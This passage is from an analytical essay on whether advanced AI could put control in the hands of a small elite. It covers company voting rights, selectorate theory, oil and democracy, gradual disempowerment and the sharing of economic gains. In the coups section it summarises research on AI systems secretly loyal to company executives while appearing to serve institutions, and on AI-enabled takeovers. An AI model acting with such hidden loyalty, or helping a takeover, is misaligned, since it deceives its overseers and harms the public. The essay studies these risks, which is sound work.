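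Voting rights give some idea of how many people control a company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus describes five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary shareholders together have 49.9%. The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, and selling new shares to others does not dilute it (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

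The effective number overstates how widely power is spread here. Whoever has 50.1% wins every vote that needs a simple majority, so in practice there is one holder, but the formula gives about 4 if thousands of small investors hold the other 49.9%. Seven people, with one vote each, control that majority holder. If they also decide by simple majority, four of them can determine how the 50.1% is voted.

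However, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. This may be a real check on the founders, since boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees, so this power would still rest with very few people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

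Shareholder votes determine only part of what happens inside a company. Shareholders rarely choose what a model refuses to do, but a few engineers with access to the training process may be able to change it. Employees can also argue, leak information, resign or refuse to do the work, so executives who need thousands of employees have to keep most of them willing to cooperate. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that this may change as AI systems replace staff within the leading organisations, leaving very few people in command of a huge amount of work. The number of people with a real say in decisions could then fall from thousands to a handful, even if ownership and market share stayed the same.

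### Access and vetoes

AI looks far more widely held if we count users, since millions of people can use a leading model for a modest fee. But they do not always get its full capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. The version on general sale refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, though OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a special programme.

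OpenAI had an obvious reason for the limit, since a model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous if misused. The limit also lets the company and the testers it picks do things that other customers cannot. Whether or not wider access would be better, a count of who holds advanced AI should therefore be based on the restricted version. Hadshar adds that companies already use some models without releasing them, and expects access to the best models to narrow further if capabilities grow more dangerous or competition weakens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access among the main risk factors for a coup that needs little human support.

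Two people who each own half of a machine share it, but if each can veto its use, neither can use it unless the other agrees. Several bodies have some power of this kind over the leading developers. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above the company, has a board committee that governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Paul Christiano sits on it, according to the introduction to his lectures (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Anthropic's trust can dismiss most of the company's board. Cloud companies can withdraw computing power, and governments can regulate, prosecute or seize the developers.

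Governments can also influence companies informally. *Quando o Estado precisa dos multimilionários*, an opinion article in Diário de Notícias, recounts that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in late 2026, President Trump pressed the board to keep him, citing the national interest, and the company reversed the decision. The dispute was about Huang's job, not the use of an AI system, but it suggests how much pressure a president can put on even a very valuable company.

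More people can stop a leading AI company than can direct one. But most of those who can stop one sit on small boards and committees or at the top of governments, and the public can exercise a veto only indirectly, through elections and courts. A veto also stops being a check when its holder joins forces with the person it is supposed to restrain.

### Rivals, open models and prices

The best evidence against lasting concentration is that no company stays far ahead for long. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. *Could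 a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of each other. This is good evidence against a monopoly but weaker evidence that control is spreading, because the lead has been passing between the same few companies.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, spread control more widely. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't take them back, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model for their own purposes. This gives outsiders close to the control a developer has, but Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. To run a large model for many users, outsiders will probably also have to rent hardware from one of the five companies that own most of it.

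Falling prices have a similar effect on access. The price of a given level of AI performance has dropped steeply over the past few years, and new hardware should push it down further. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing power by the usual measure grew 2.6 times. Lower prices let many more people benefit from a model, but don't give them any say over how it behaves.

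Other governments are also trying to reduce their dependence. GZERO Media cites estimates that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, and that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over a decade. At that cost, few countries could afford independence on their own.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Christiano's fear that a very powerful system, or the techniques behind it, might leak or be stolen if the company that built it delayed release for safety reasons. Theft would end the company's exclusive control, but the most likely thief may be another government, in which case only one more party would gain control of the technology.

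### If a short lead becomes decisive

All this evidence comes from a period when a lead of a few months has meant a somewhat better product. It can't show how much such a lead would matter if AI systems took over AI research and each generation quickly built a better one. Cotra thinks such an intelligence explosion could give the leading company unprecedented power, even though the companies are closely matched now.

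Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, polled an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. The typical answer in a show of hands was about three months, and the audience typically expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). A show of hands is weak evidence, even from insiders, but three months is in line with the gaps Cotra describes.

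If automation made research ten times as fast, the leader would make as much progress in three months as it now makes in thirty. The makers of open-weight models are four months behind, so the leader would make forty months' worth of progress before they could automate their own research. A lag of a few months could then mean a very large gap in ability, and a rival that stayed exactly three months behind might still be unable to defend itself.

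The calculation assumes that the speed-up comes at once and lasts. Hadshar points out that an intelligence explosion may not happen, or may end quickly and let others catch up. Even a leader with a large lead would control only the technology unless it used that lead to do something that rivals and governments couldn't undo in time. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the close competition so far is weak evidence either way.

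### Two attempts to estimate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds. The panel expected power centralisation to be among the five most severe risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. It was also one of five risks that the panel gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical measures against them.

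A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. An expert who was thinking of financial losses may therefore have given a high probability without expecting anything like a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent, and they describe the results as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The study supports the claim that informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't estimate how few people will be in control.

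*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 forecast by an author who posts as nonplus, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The forecast assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people succeed in aligning AI systems with their controllers. These are roughly the conditions assumed in the first premise of the argument about the elite. For someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the forecast implies a risk of about 11.5%, plus any risk from cases where they don't both hold.

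More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. In the second, the company's partner is the person best placed to veto its plans. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. If this is right, voting rights inside AI companies matter less than they seem to, and limits on presidents and ruling parties matter more.

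The forecast relies heavily on personal judgement. Its ranges are wide, and nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into smaller questions can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. There are no past cases of superintelligence to check the figures against, and another careful forecaster could reasonably arrive at 5% or 50%.

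The other 77% does not stand for control by the public, because it includes control by groups that are too large to count in the forecast but small enough to satisfy the second premise. Such a group could be a ruling party's central committee of 300 people, or the boards and senior executives of half a dozen companies acting together.

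## Whether controllers would still need everyone else

A ruling committee of 300 people cannot run a country alone. It needs soldiers to fight for it, officials to carry out its decisions, and workers and taxpayers to provide what it spends. The third premise of the argument about the elite is that machines will end this need. The fourth is that everyone else will be unable to resist or correct the controllers. The third premise makes the fourth more likely, but either could be true without the other. For example, pensioners do no paid work but can still help vote a government out.

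### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that modern states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that governments became more responsive because rulers needed labour, taxes and military service. A ruler who wants motivated soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to build schools and grant political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the same need led autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

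Mass armies are a familiar example, although Kulveit and colleagues mention them only in passing and do not test the claim. Britain gave almost all men over 21 the vote in 1918, after two years of conscription. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union conscripted many millions of men without giving them any real choice of government, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Soldiers have something to bargain with when a ruler needs them, but they must be able to act together to use it.

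Officials and police also have some power as individuals. A clerk can lose a file, and a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot safely mistreat the part of the population its security forces come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without being forced.

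Machines may replace people in these roles at very different times. A government could automate most of its paperwork long before robots could hold a street, and it would still need its soldiers until then.

### The price of support

Selectorate theory offers a way to measure this dependence. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in 2003, and *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) extended it to cover revolutions. The selectorate is everyone who has a real say in choosing the leader and some prospect of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It might be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and party officials in a dictatorship.

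Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash or contracts, which only its members receive. They can also provide public goods, such as clean water or a free press, which benefit everyone. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains that a leader has to reward the coalition just enough that its members would not do better by defecting to a rival.

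In a simplified version, a ruler has revenue R and needs W supporters. He can divide the money among them, so that each gets R/W, or spend it all on a public good worth b to each person. The supporters prefer the public good if b is greater than R/W, or equivalently if W is greater than R/b. If R is 1,000,000 and b is 5, the threshold is 200,000 supporters.

| Supporters needed | Private payment to each | Value of the public good to each | What supporters prefer |
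|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | Public good |
| 200,000 | 5 | 5 | No preference |
| 50,000 | 20 | 5 | Private payment |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | Private payment |

In a country of 10 million people, the public good would be worth 50 million in total, fifty times its cost. If machines reduced the number of supporters the ruler needed to 1,000, he would still not provide it, because each supporter would give up 1,000 to get 5. This would be true even if the ruler did not dislike the other 9,999,000 people.

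The ruler also does not have to hand over all the money. A rival can promise the ruler's supporters a large payment for switching sides, but cannot credibly promise them a permanent place, because once in power he will choose the people he likes best. Suppose the selectorate has 100,000 members, so each has a 1% chance of being among the rival's 1,000 lasting supporters. Suppose also that there are no public goods and that people value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment now. The rival can offer each defector 1,000 once, followed by that 1% chance. The ruler can keep his supporters by paying each of them about 101 a year, which leaves him almost 90% of the revenue. If the selectorate had only 2,000 members, a defector would have a 50% chance of a lasting place, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about 182 a year.

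The full model adds taxes and revolts. Public goods raise tax revenue, because healthy and informed people produce more. But some public goods, including free speech and freedom of assembly, also help people organise against the government. A leader who fears a revolution can therefore provide more public goods, so that people have less to complain about, or give up some tax revenue by cutting them, so that people find it harder to act together.

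Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this with an example, using invented numbers, in which revolt is a credible threat only if the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. With a smaller coalition, discontented people cannot organise, and with a larger one, people are fairly satisfied even though they could organise. Within that range, the leader does better to cut public goods if the coalition has fewer than about 494 members and to add them if it is larger. If machines let a ruler rely on an ever smaller coalition, he would first have reason to answer unrest with repression, and might eventually have little unrest to fear.

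Revenue that does not depend on citizens' work, such as money from oil or foreign aid, makes repression more attractive to a ruler, who loses less when repression makes people less productive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on data from many countries and report that governments with such revenue tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. An economy run by machines would be an extreme case, since a ruler could close every newspaper and university and lose almost no output.

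These tests measure coalition size on a five-point scale, so they compare broad kinds of regime. They provide little evidence about a ruler who needs only a dozen people, since no modern state has had one. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that coalition size affected what leaders provide more than their time in power did. This supports the theory, although two of the three researchers helped develop it.

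The theory also implies that members of an elite have a reason to resist attempts to shrink it. Those who kept their places would get larger payments, but none of them can be sure of being kept. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that a leader normally has to carry out a purge by surprise. In July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading figures to a meeting and announced that he had discovered a plot. He read out 68 names one at a time, and armed guards escorted out those who would not leave, while the men who remained cheered. Hussein still needed the guards to obey him, and robots might have obeyed more reliably.

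In an election, however, the law determines how many supporters a leader needs, regardless of what those supporters can produce. A president who needs 40 million votes still needs them after machines have taken over those voters' jobs. Machines reduce the size of the coalition only if they also let rulers get away with ignoring elections or winning them unfairly. The fourth premise therefore does not follow from the third.

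### Oil and democracy

Oil is a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less, because oil production can bring in a lot of money while employing few workers. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a country's democracy score (from 0 to 10) five years later. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and worldwide changes in a given year.

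Countries that exported more fuel tended to be less democratic. Saudi Arabia's fuel exports were worth about 34% of its economy in 1995. Ross's estimate implies that such a country would score about 1.2 points lower on democracy than an otherwise similar country with no fuel exports. Other mineral exports had an effect of about the same size.

Ross discusses three possible explanations. Governments with oil money may keep taxes low and buy off opponents. They may also spend the money on larger security forces. Or oil-based growth may never produce the educated and specialised workers whose skills give them bargaining power against an elite. Not all specialists accept the claim about taxes. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand representation, though heavy taxes had caused revolts.

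Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. His main result may therefore reflect lasting differences between countries that are unrelated to oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their criticism on the point that a country's reliance on resources is not an accident. Unmeasured features of its history might explain both the reliance and the lack of democracy. They collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no systematic tendency for resources to prevent democracy. They looked separately at 53 countries that relied on resources and concluded that in 45 of them the resources had helped democracy or made no difference.

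In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross used the same data and replied that the long time span hid a change. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, at 2007 prices, and in 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies also took most of the profits. Then governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies.

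Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. The effect after 1980 also held when they compared each country with itself over time. They objected to the analysis of the 53 countries because it had no comparison group. Most of those countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil became democratic much faster.

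Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several statistical methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. The reply by Andersen and Ross seems stronger, because it explains why a real effect would not have shown up for most of the period since 1800. But whether the effect appears depends on the choice of method, so it is not a firm basis for predictions about a different technology.

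Oil's political effect is also mainly on autocracies. Andersen and Ross argue that oil makes an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, which does not imply that a democracy with a new source of income will collapse. Oil also did little to make governments less dependent on their people while foreign companies kept the profits. Similarly, governments would still need other taxpayers if AI companies kept most of the profits from AI, but they might not if they nationalised the companies or taxed them heavily.

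### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the comparison with oil to AI. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. Once AI does the work, the first reason disappears. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies gains no revenue by educating its citizens, and companies gain nothing by employing them.

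Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Drago and Laine expect wealth from AI to give rulers even less reason to invest in their people than wealth from oil does. Even an oil state needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, while AI and robots could eventually do those jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop the rest of the economy. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to pay for the schools.

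Oil states have varied in how well they provide for their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats came to power in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

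Neither ruler needed a productive population, so the third premise cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. If they are right, the fourth premise matters much more than the third, because people whose work is useless can still do well if they remain a threat. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone for long. They expect AI to help governments spot nearly every serious threat, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

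Norway is their main example of a country that escaped the curse. It owns a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident, and spends its oil income largely for the public's benefit. The state also controls a third of the Oslo Stock Exchange, according to *It is troubling to see how little of the state's enormous dividend* (Timmermans, 2026). A Norwegian government therefore has access to vast wealth that it does not collect from wage earners, yet it still answers to them.

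Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from Congo, the work's example of failure, in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. The criticism is fair, but Masi and Ricciuti's research doesn't rest on those two countries alone.

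Norway shows that a government can receive a huge oil income without work from most of its people and keep serving them. But about 70% of the state's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, the police and the army, so Norway's example does not show that the government would keep serving people who had nothing else to offer. No country has yet tested whether good institutions survive when they no longer need their staff.

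### Coups with few supporters

Rulers who seize power suddenly also need other people's help, and Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove that need too. Their 2025 report is about AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Such systems would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons research, and could control robots that replace soldiers. Established democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. The report describes three ways a small group could get around this obstacle.

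The first is to make AI systems loyal to a single leader. This can begin without a plot, because a head of state who is also commander-in-chief can ask for military systems to follow his orders without seeming to ask for anything unusual. The systems might also have to obey the law, but in a constitutional crisis officials may disagree about what the law requires, and designers may never have settled whether the law or the leader's orders come first. Davidson and colleagues worry most about decisions made during a war or an emergency, when there is little time for scrutiny. They add that a coup does not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when nobody else intervened.

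The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider executives at leading AI companies the most likely culprits, especially if AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed. Compromised systems could then help build the next generation, until some of them worked in governments and armies. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such deception was still crude and easy to discover in 2025, and that hiding it in a prominent system would have been very difficult.

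The third is exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials could use the most capable systems, they would have better advice, better weapons research and stronger means of persuasion than anyone who might oppose them. They could also hide how capable the systems were. Davidson and colleagues recognise that a small group would find it hard to take over if everyone had comparable systems, because others could keep it in check.

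That concession supports the best reply to the report, which is that rivals and governments would notice a takeover attempt. A leader who wants to replace people with loyal machines needs their cooperation until the replacement is complete. Officers have to accept the robots, legislators have to pay for them, and engineers have to build them. Any of them can object, resign or warn the public. Competing companies and foreign governments also have strong reasons to look for signs of a takeover. So does a company's own government, which is the main reason nonplus considered takeovers led by AI company heads unlikely.

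The reply is strong against a plot by outsiders or by one company. It is weaker if the plotter heads the government that is supposed to detect the plot, and weaker still if every step has an ordinary justification. For example, few officers would resign because the president wanted faster drones. Much depends on whether anyone has decided, before the machines are deployed, what they should do when a president and a court give them conflicting orders. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards of this sort.

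The leader of a successful coup might not even need the people who had helped him. Davidson and colleagues point out that he could replace his closest allies with AI systems too. The allies can foresee this, and selectorate theory implies that they should be reluctant to help him. But each might hope to be among those he keeps, and a plotter who secretly controls the AI systems may not need many allies.

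### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which nobody seizes power. Companies replace workers because machines are cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to competitors. Governments automate their offices and armies because rival states are doing it. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but together these decisions remove institutions' reasons for serving people.

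Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions aligned with their interests. One is deliberate, such as voting or boycotting. The other is implicit and comes from institutions needing people to function. They think we underestimate this second influence because we have never seen it absent. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would lose less by neglecting its citizens, and one with automated police would lose less by angering them. If the state then supported people who had lost their incomes, citizens would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

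Elections might continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. Eventually citizens and even politicians might have little influence over important decisions. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues consider, the state treats people as a nuisance, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

A coup gives some humans what they want, but in gradual disempowerment the people at the top may lose control along with everyone else, because they cannot follow what the machines are doing and would fall behind if they stopped using them. Kaczynski described a similar drift into dependence on machines. If the process were completed, no human elite would be in control. An intermediate stage, in which owners and officials still direct the machines but voters matter less each year, would fit the argument that human control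 serves only a narrow elite well.

Voters may keep their legal power after their work has lost its value, but *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open whether that power would still matter. Retired people are an encouraging precedent, because many democracies spend generously on them even though they don't work. A party that neglected 50 million unemployed voters would give its rivals an easy way to win. Votes would become meaningless only if every major party neglected these people, or if no party could change what the machines did.

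Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a society that still runs on human work. The soldiers and judges who uphold pensioners' right to vote are their children and neighbours, and expect to retire one day. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the precedent, but it does not show that voters would be powerless. They could use the vote to protect their position while the police and the courts were still human.

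*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is doubtful if the process itself causes mass unemployment and unrest. Angry voters might tax or ban some uses of AI, and companies might have fewer customers able to afford their products. But a country that slowed down would risk falling behind others, and Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure will keep the process going.

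### Surveillance and revolt

People who have lost their votes and their jobs can still protest. Kulveit and colleagues regard revolution as a last resort whose threat has always limited what governments can do, and they expect AI to weaken that threat. Human police can watch only a small part of a population closely, while AI systems might watch nearly all of it and could help a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Davidson and colleagues add that strikes might fail because AI systems could do the strikers' work.

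Surveillance could also change the trade-off that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe. In their model, a ruler who restricts information and movement to prevent revolt also makes people less productive. With precise surveillance, he might let scientists and merchants talk and travel freely and interfere only when people started to organise. He could then have most of the economic benefit of an open society with much less political risk, even before machines took over the work.

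These arguments are about what AI could do, and the history of oil states is a reason for caution. Before 1979 the Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, as Ross notes, and a revolution overthrew him anyway. His army was large and well equipped, but its soldiers had to decide whether to keep shooting at the crowds. Strikes by oil workers had also cut off much of the revenue that paid for the army. Automating both the army and the oil fields would remove these weaknesses, but a ruler who had only excellent surveillance would still depend on soldiers and oil workers.

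### The people who keep the machines running

Physical work may be the last kind that machines take over. Data centres need electricians, chip factories need technicians, and power lines need repairs after storms. Drago and Laine treat this as a temporary obstacle that better robots will remove. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They also say that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks, so a low hourly price is of little use until then.

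While the obstacle lasts, it helps the people who do the essential work much more than everyone else. Suppose the ruler in the earlier example, who has revenue of 1,000,000, needs 10,000 technicians as well as his 1,000 political supporters. He can pay each of these 11,000 people about 91. They will still prefer that to a public good worth 5, and the rest of the population will get nothing.

The calculation assumes that the technicians care only about themselves. If each of the 11,000 cared about 18 other people as much as about himself, the public good would be worth 95 to him, counting what those people received, and he would prefer it to the payment. This may be why depending on even a fairly small number of people can restrain a ruler. Electricians and policemen, unlike robots doing the same jobs, have relatives and friends outside the elite.

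## Whether benefits spread when control does not

People may live well even under a ruler who does not need their work. New technology has usually benefited its users far more than its owners, without anyone intending it. The fifth premise of the argument about the elite is that the controllers decide what everyone else receives. If markets would pass on most of the gains from AI whatever the controllers wanted, the premise would be wrong about people's standard of living, even if it were right about their power.

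### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $100 chair for $90. It keeps the whole $10 saving if it still charges $100, but if competition forces the price down to $91, it keeps $1 and its customers get the other $9. The firm's share shrinks further as rivals copy the method.

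Nordhaus therefore needed two numbers: the share of the gain that innovators capture at first, and the speed at which they lose it. He inferred the first from the relation between productivity and profits in American business from 1948 to 2001, and put it at about 7%. He judged that innovators lose about 20% of their advantage each year. In a simplified version of the calculation, an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year, and people discount future benefits at 9% a year. Innovators then keep

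0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

Nordhaus's (2005) follow-up, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators captured a tiny fraction of the social return.

Early evidence on AI services fits this pattern. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used a survey that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated that American consumers gained about $97 billion in benefits in 2024, beyond what they paid. OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was about $4 billion. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test had fallen more than 280-fold in two years. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying.

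People's answers about hypothetical payments are only a rough guide to value, but even if the true figure were a quarter of the estimated $97 billion, consumers would have gained much more than the companies did. This is the best reason to think that a few people could control AI without keeping its benefits to themselves.

However, the 2.2% is an average from an economy in which rivals soon copied most innovations. If a company captured half the gain at first and lost only 5% of its advantage each year, by the same formula it would keep 32% of the gain overall. A leading company that automated its research might be in that position.

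Customers also need an income. Cheap AI services can give unemployed people excellent medical advice, but they still have to pay rent and buy food. Nordhaus's estimate divides the gains between innovators and everybody else, a group that includes landlords and shareholders as well as people who work for a living.

### Sixty years of British wages

British workers waited decades for their share of the gains from industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. He called this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

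Over the whole 120 years, output per worker therefore grew to about 2.8 times its original level and wages to about 2.5 times. The benefits did spread, but someone who started work in 1780 probably did not live to see it. Historians dispute the wage figures, and Gregory Clark's series shows faster wage growth in the early decades.

Allen's explanation relies mostly on markets and doesn't require anyone to have forced employers to share the gains. The new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Factory owners then saved and invested much of their profit, and once workers had enough machinery, their wages grew along with output.

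*Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, gives politics a much larger role. It argues that higher productivity raises wages only if new technology makes workers more useful, instead of merely replacing them, and if workers have enough power to claim some of the gain. Medieval mills mainly enriched the lords and the Church. The cotton gin made the American South a great exporter, but the enslaved people who grew the cotton could not claim any of the proceeds. In Britain, trade unions were illegal from 1799 to 1824, and few working men could vote before 1867. On this view, wages caught up with productivity partly because workers had organised and won political rights, and partly because newer industries such as the railways created jobs.

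The British record does not show which explanation matters more, because investment, unions and voting rights all grew in the same decades. The argument about the elite may not depend on the answer. Allen's process works only while extra machines make workers more valuable, and the process in *Power and Progress* works only while workers have some power over employers or the state. Machines that could replace people completely would remove the first condition and, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, might weaken the second.

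### When a smaller share is still a gain

The labour share is the part of total income that people receive for their work. Workers can gain even if it falls, provided that total income grows enough. Let the old labour share be s₀ and the new one s₁, and let output grow to g times its old level. If the old output was Y, workers used to receive s₀ × Y in total and now receive s₁ × g × Y. They gain if the second amount is larger, which means that

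s₁ × g > s₀, or equivalently s₁ > s₀ / g.

If the labour share starts at 60% and output grows tenfold, the threshold is 60% / 10 = 6%. With an initial output of 100, the results are:

| New labour share | Workers' income before | Workers' income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 100 | 67% richer |
| 6% | 60 | 60 | none |
| 2% | 60 | 20 | 67% poorer |

Workers will therefore not necessarily be poor even if the labour share falls towards zero. The threshold depends on growth, and would be 30% if output only doubled.

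The condition concerns totals, so some workers may lose even when workers as a whole gain. It also assumes that the number of workers stays the same and that g measures growth in things workers buy. If the owners of machines become ten times as rich and bid for a fixed amount of land near cities, rents may rise much faster than other prices.

If the state passes on a fraction t of total output to workers, the condition for them to gain becomes (s₁ + t) × g > s₀. In the worst row of the table, a transfer of 4% of output would restore workers' old income. Rich countries already spend about a fifth of their output on public pensions, health care and other social programmes. Preventing poverty would therefore be cheap in an economy that had grown tenfold, and the difficulty would be getting the people who controlled the money to pay.

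### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the most careful argument that workers would pass this test without any transfers. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines an economy as having AGI once methods exist for doing every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, meaning computing power together with the energy and machinery needed for physical tasks. He assumes compute then keeps growing without limit.

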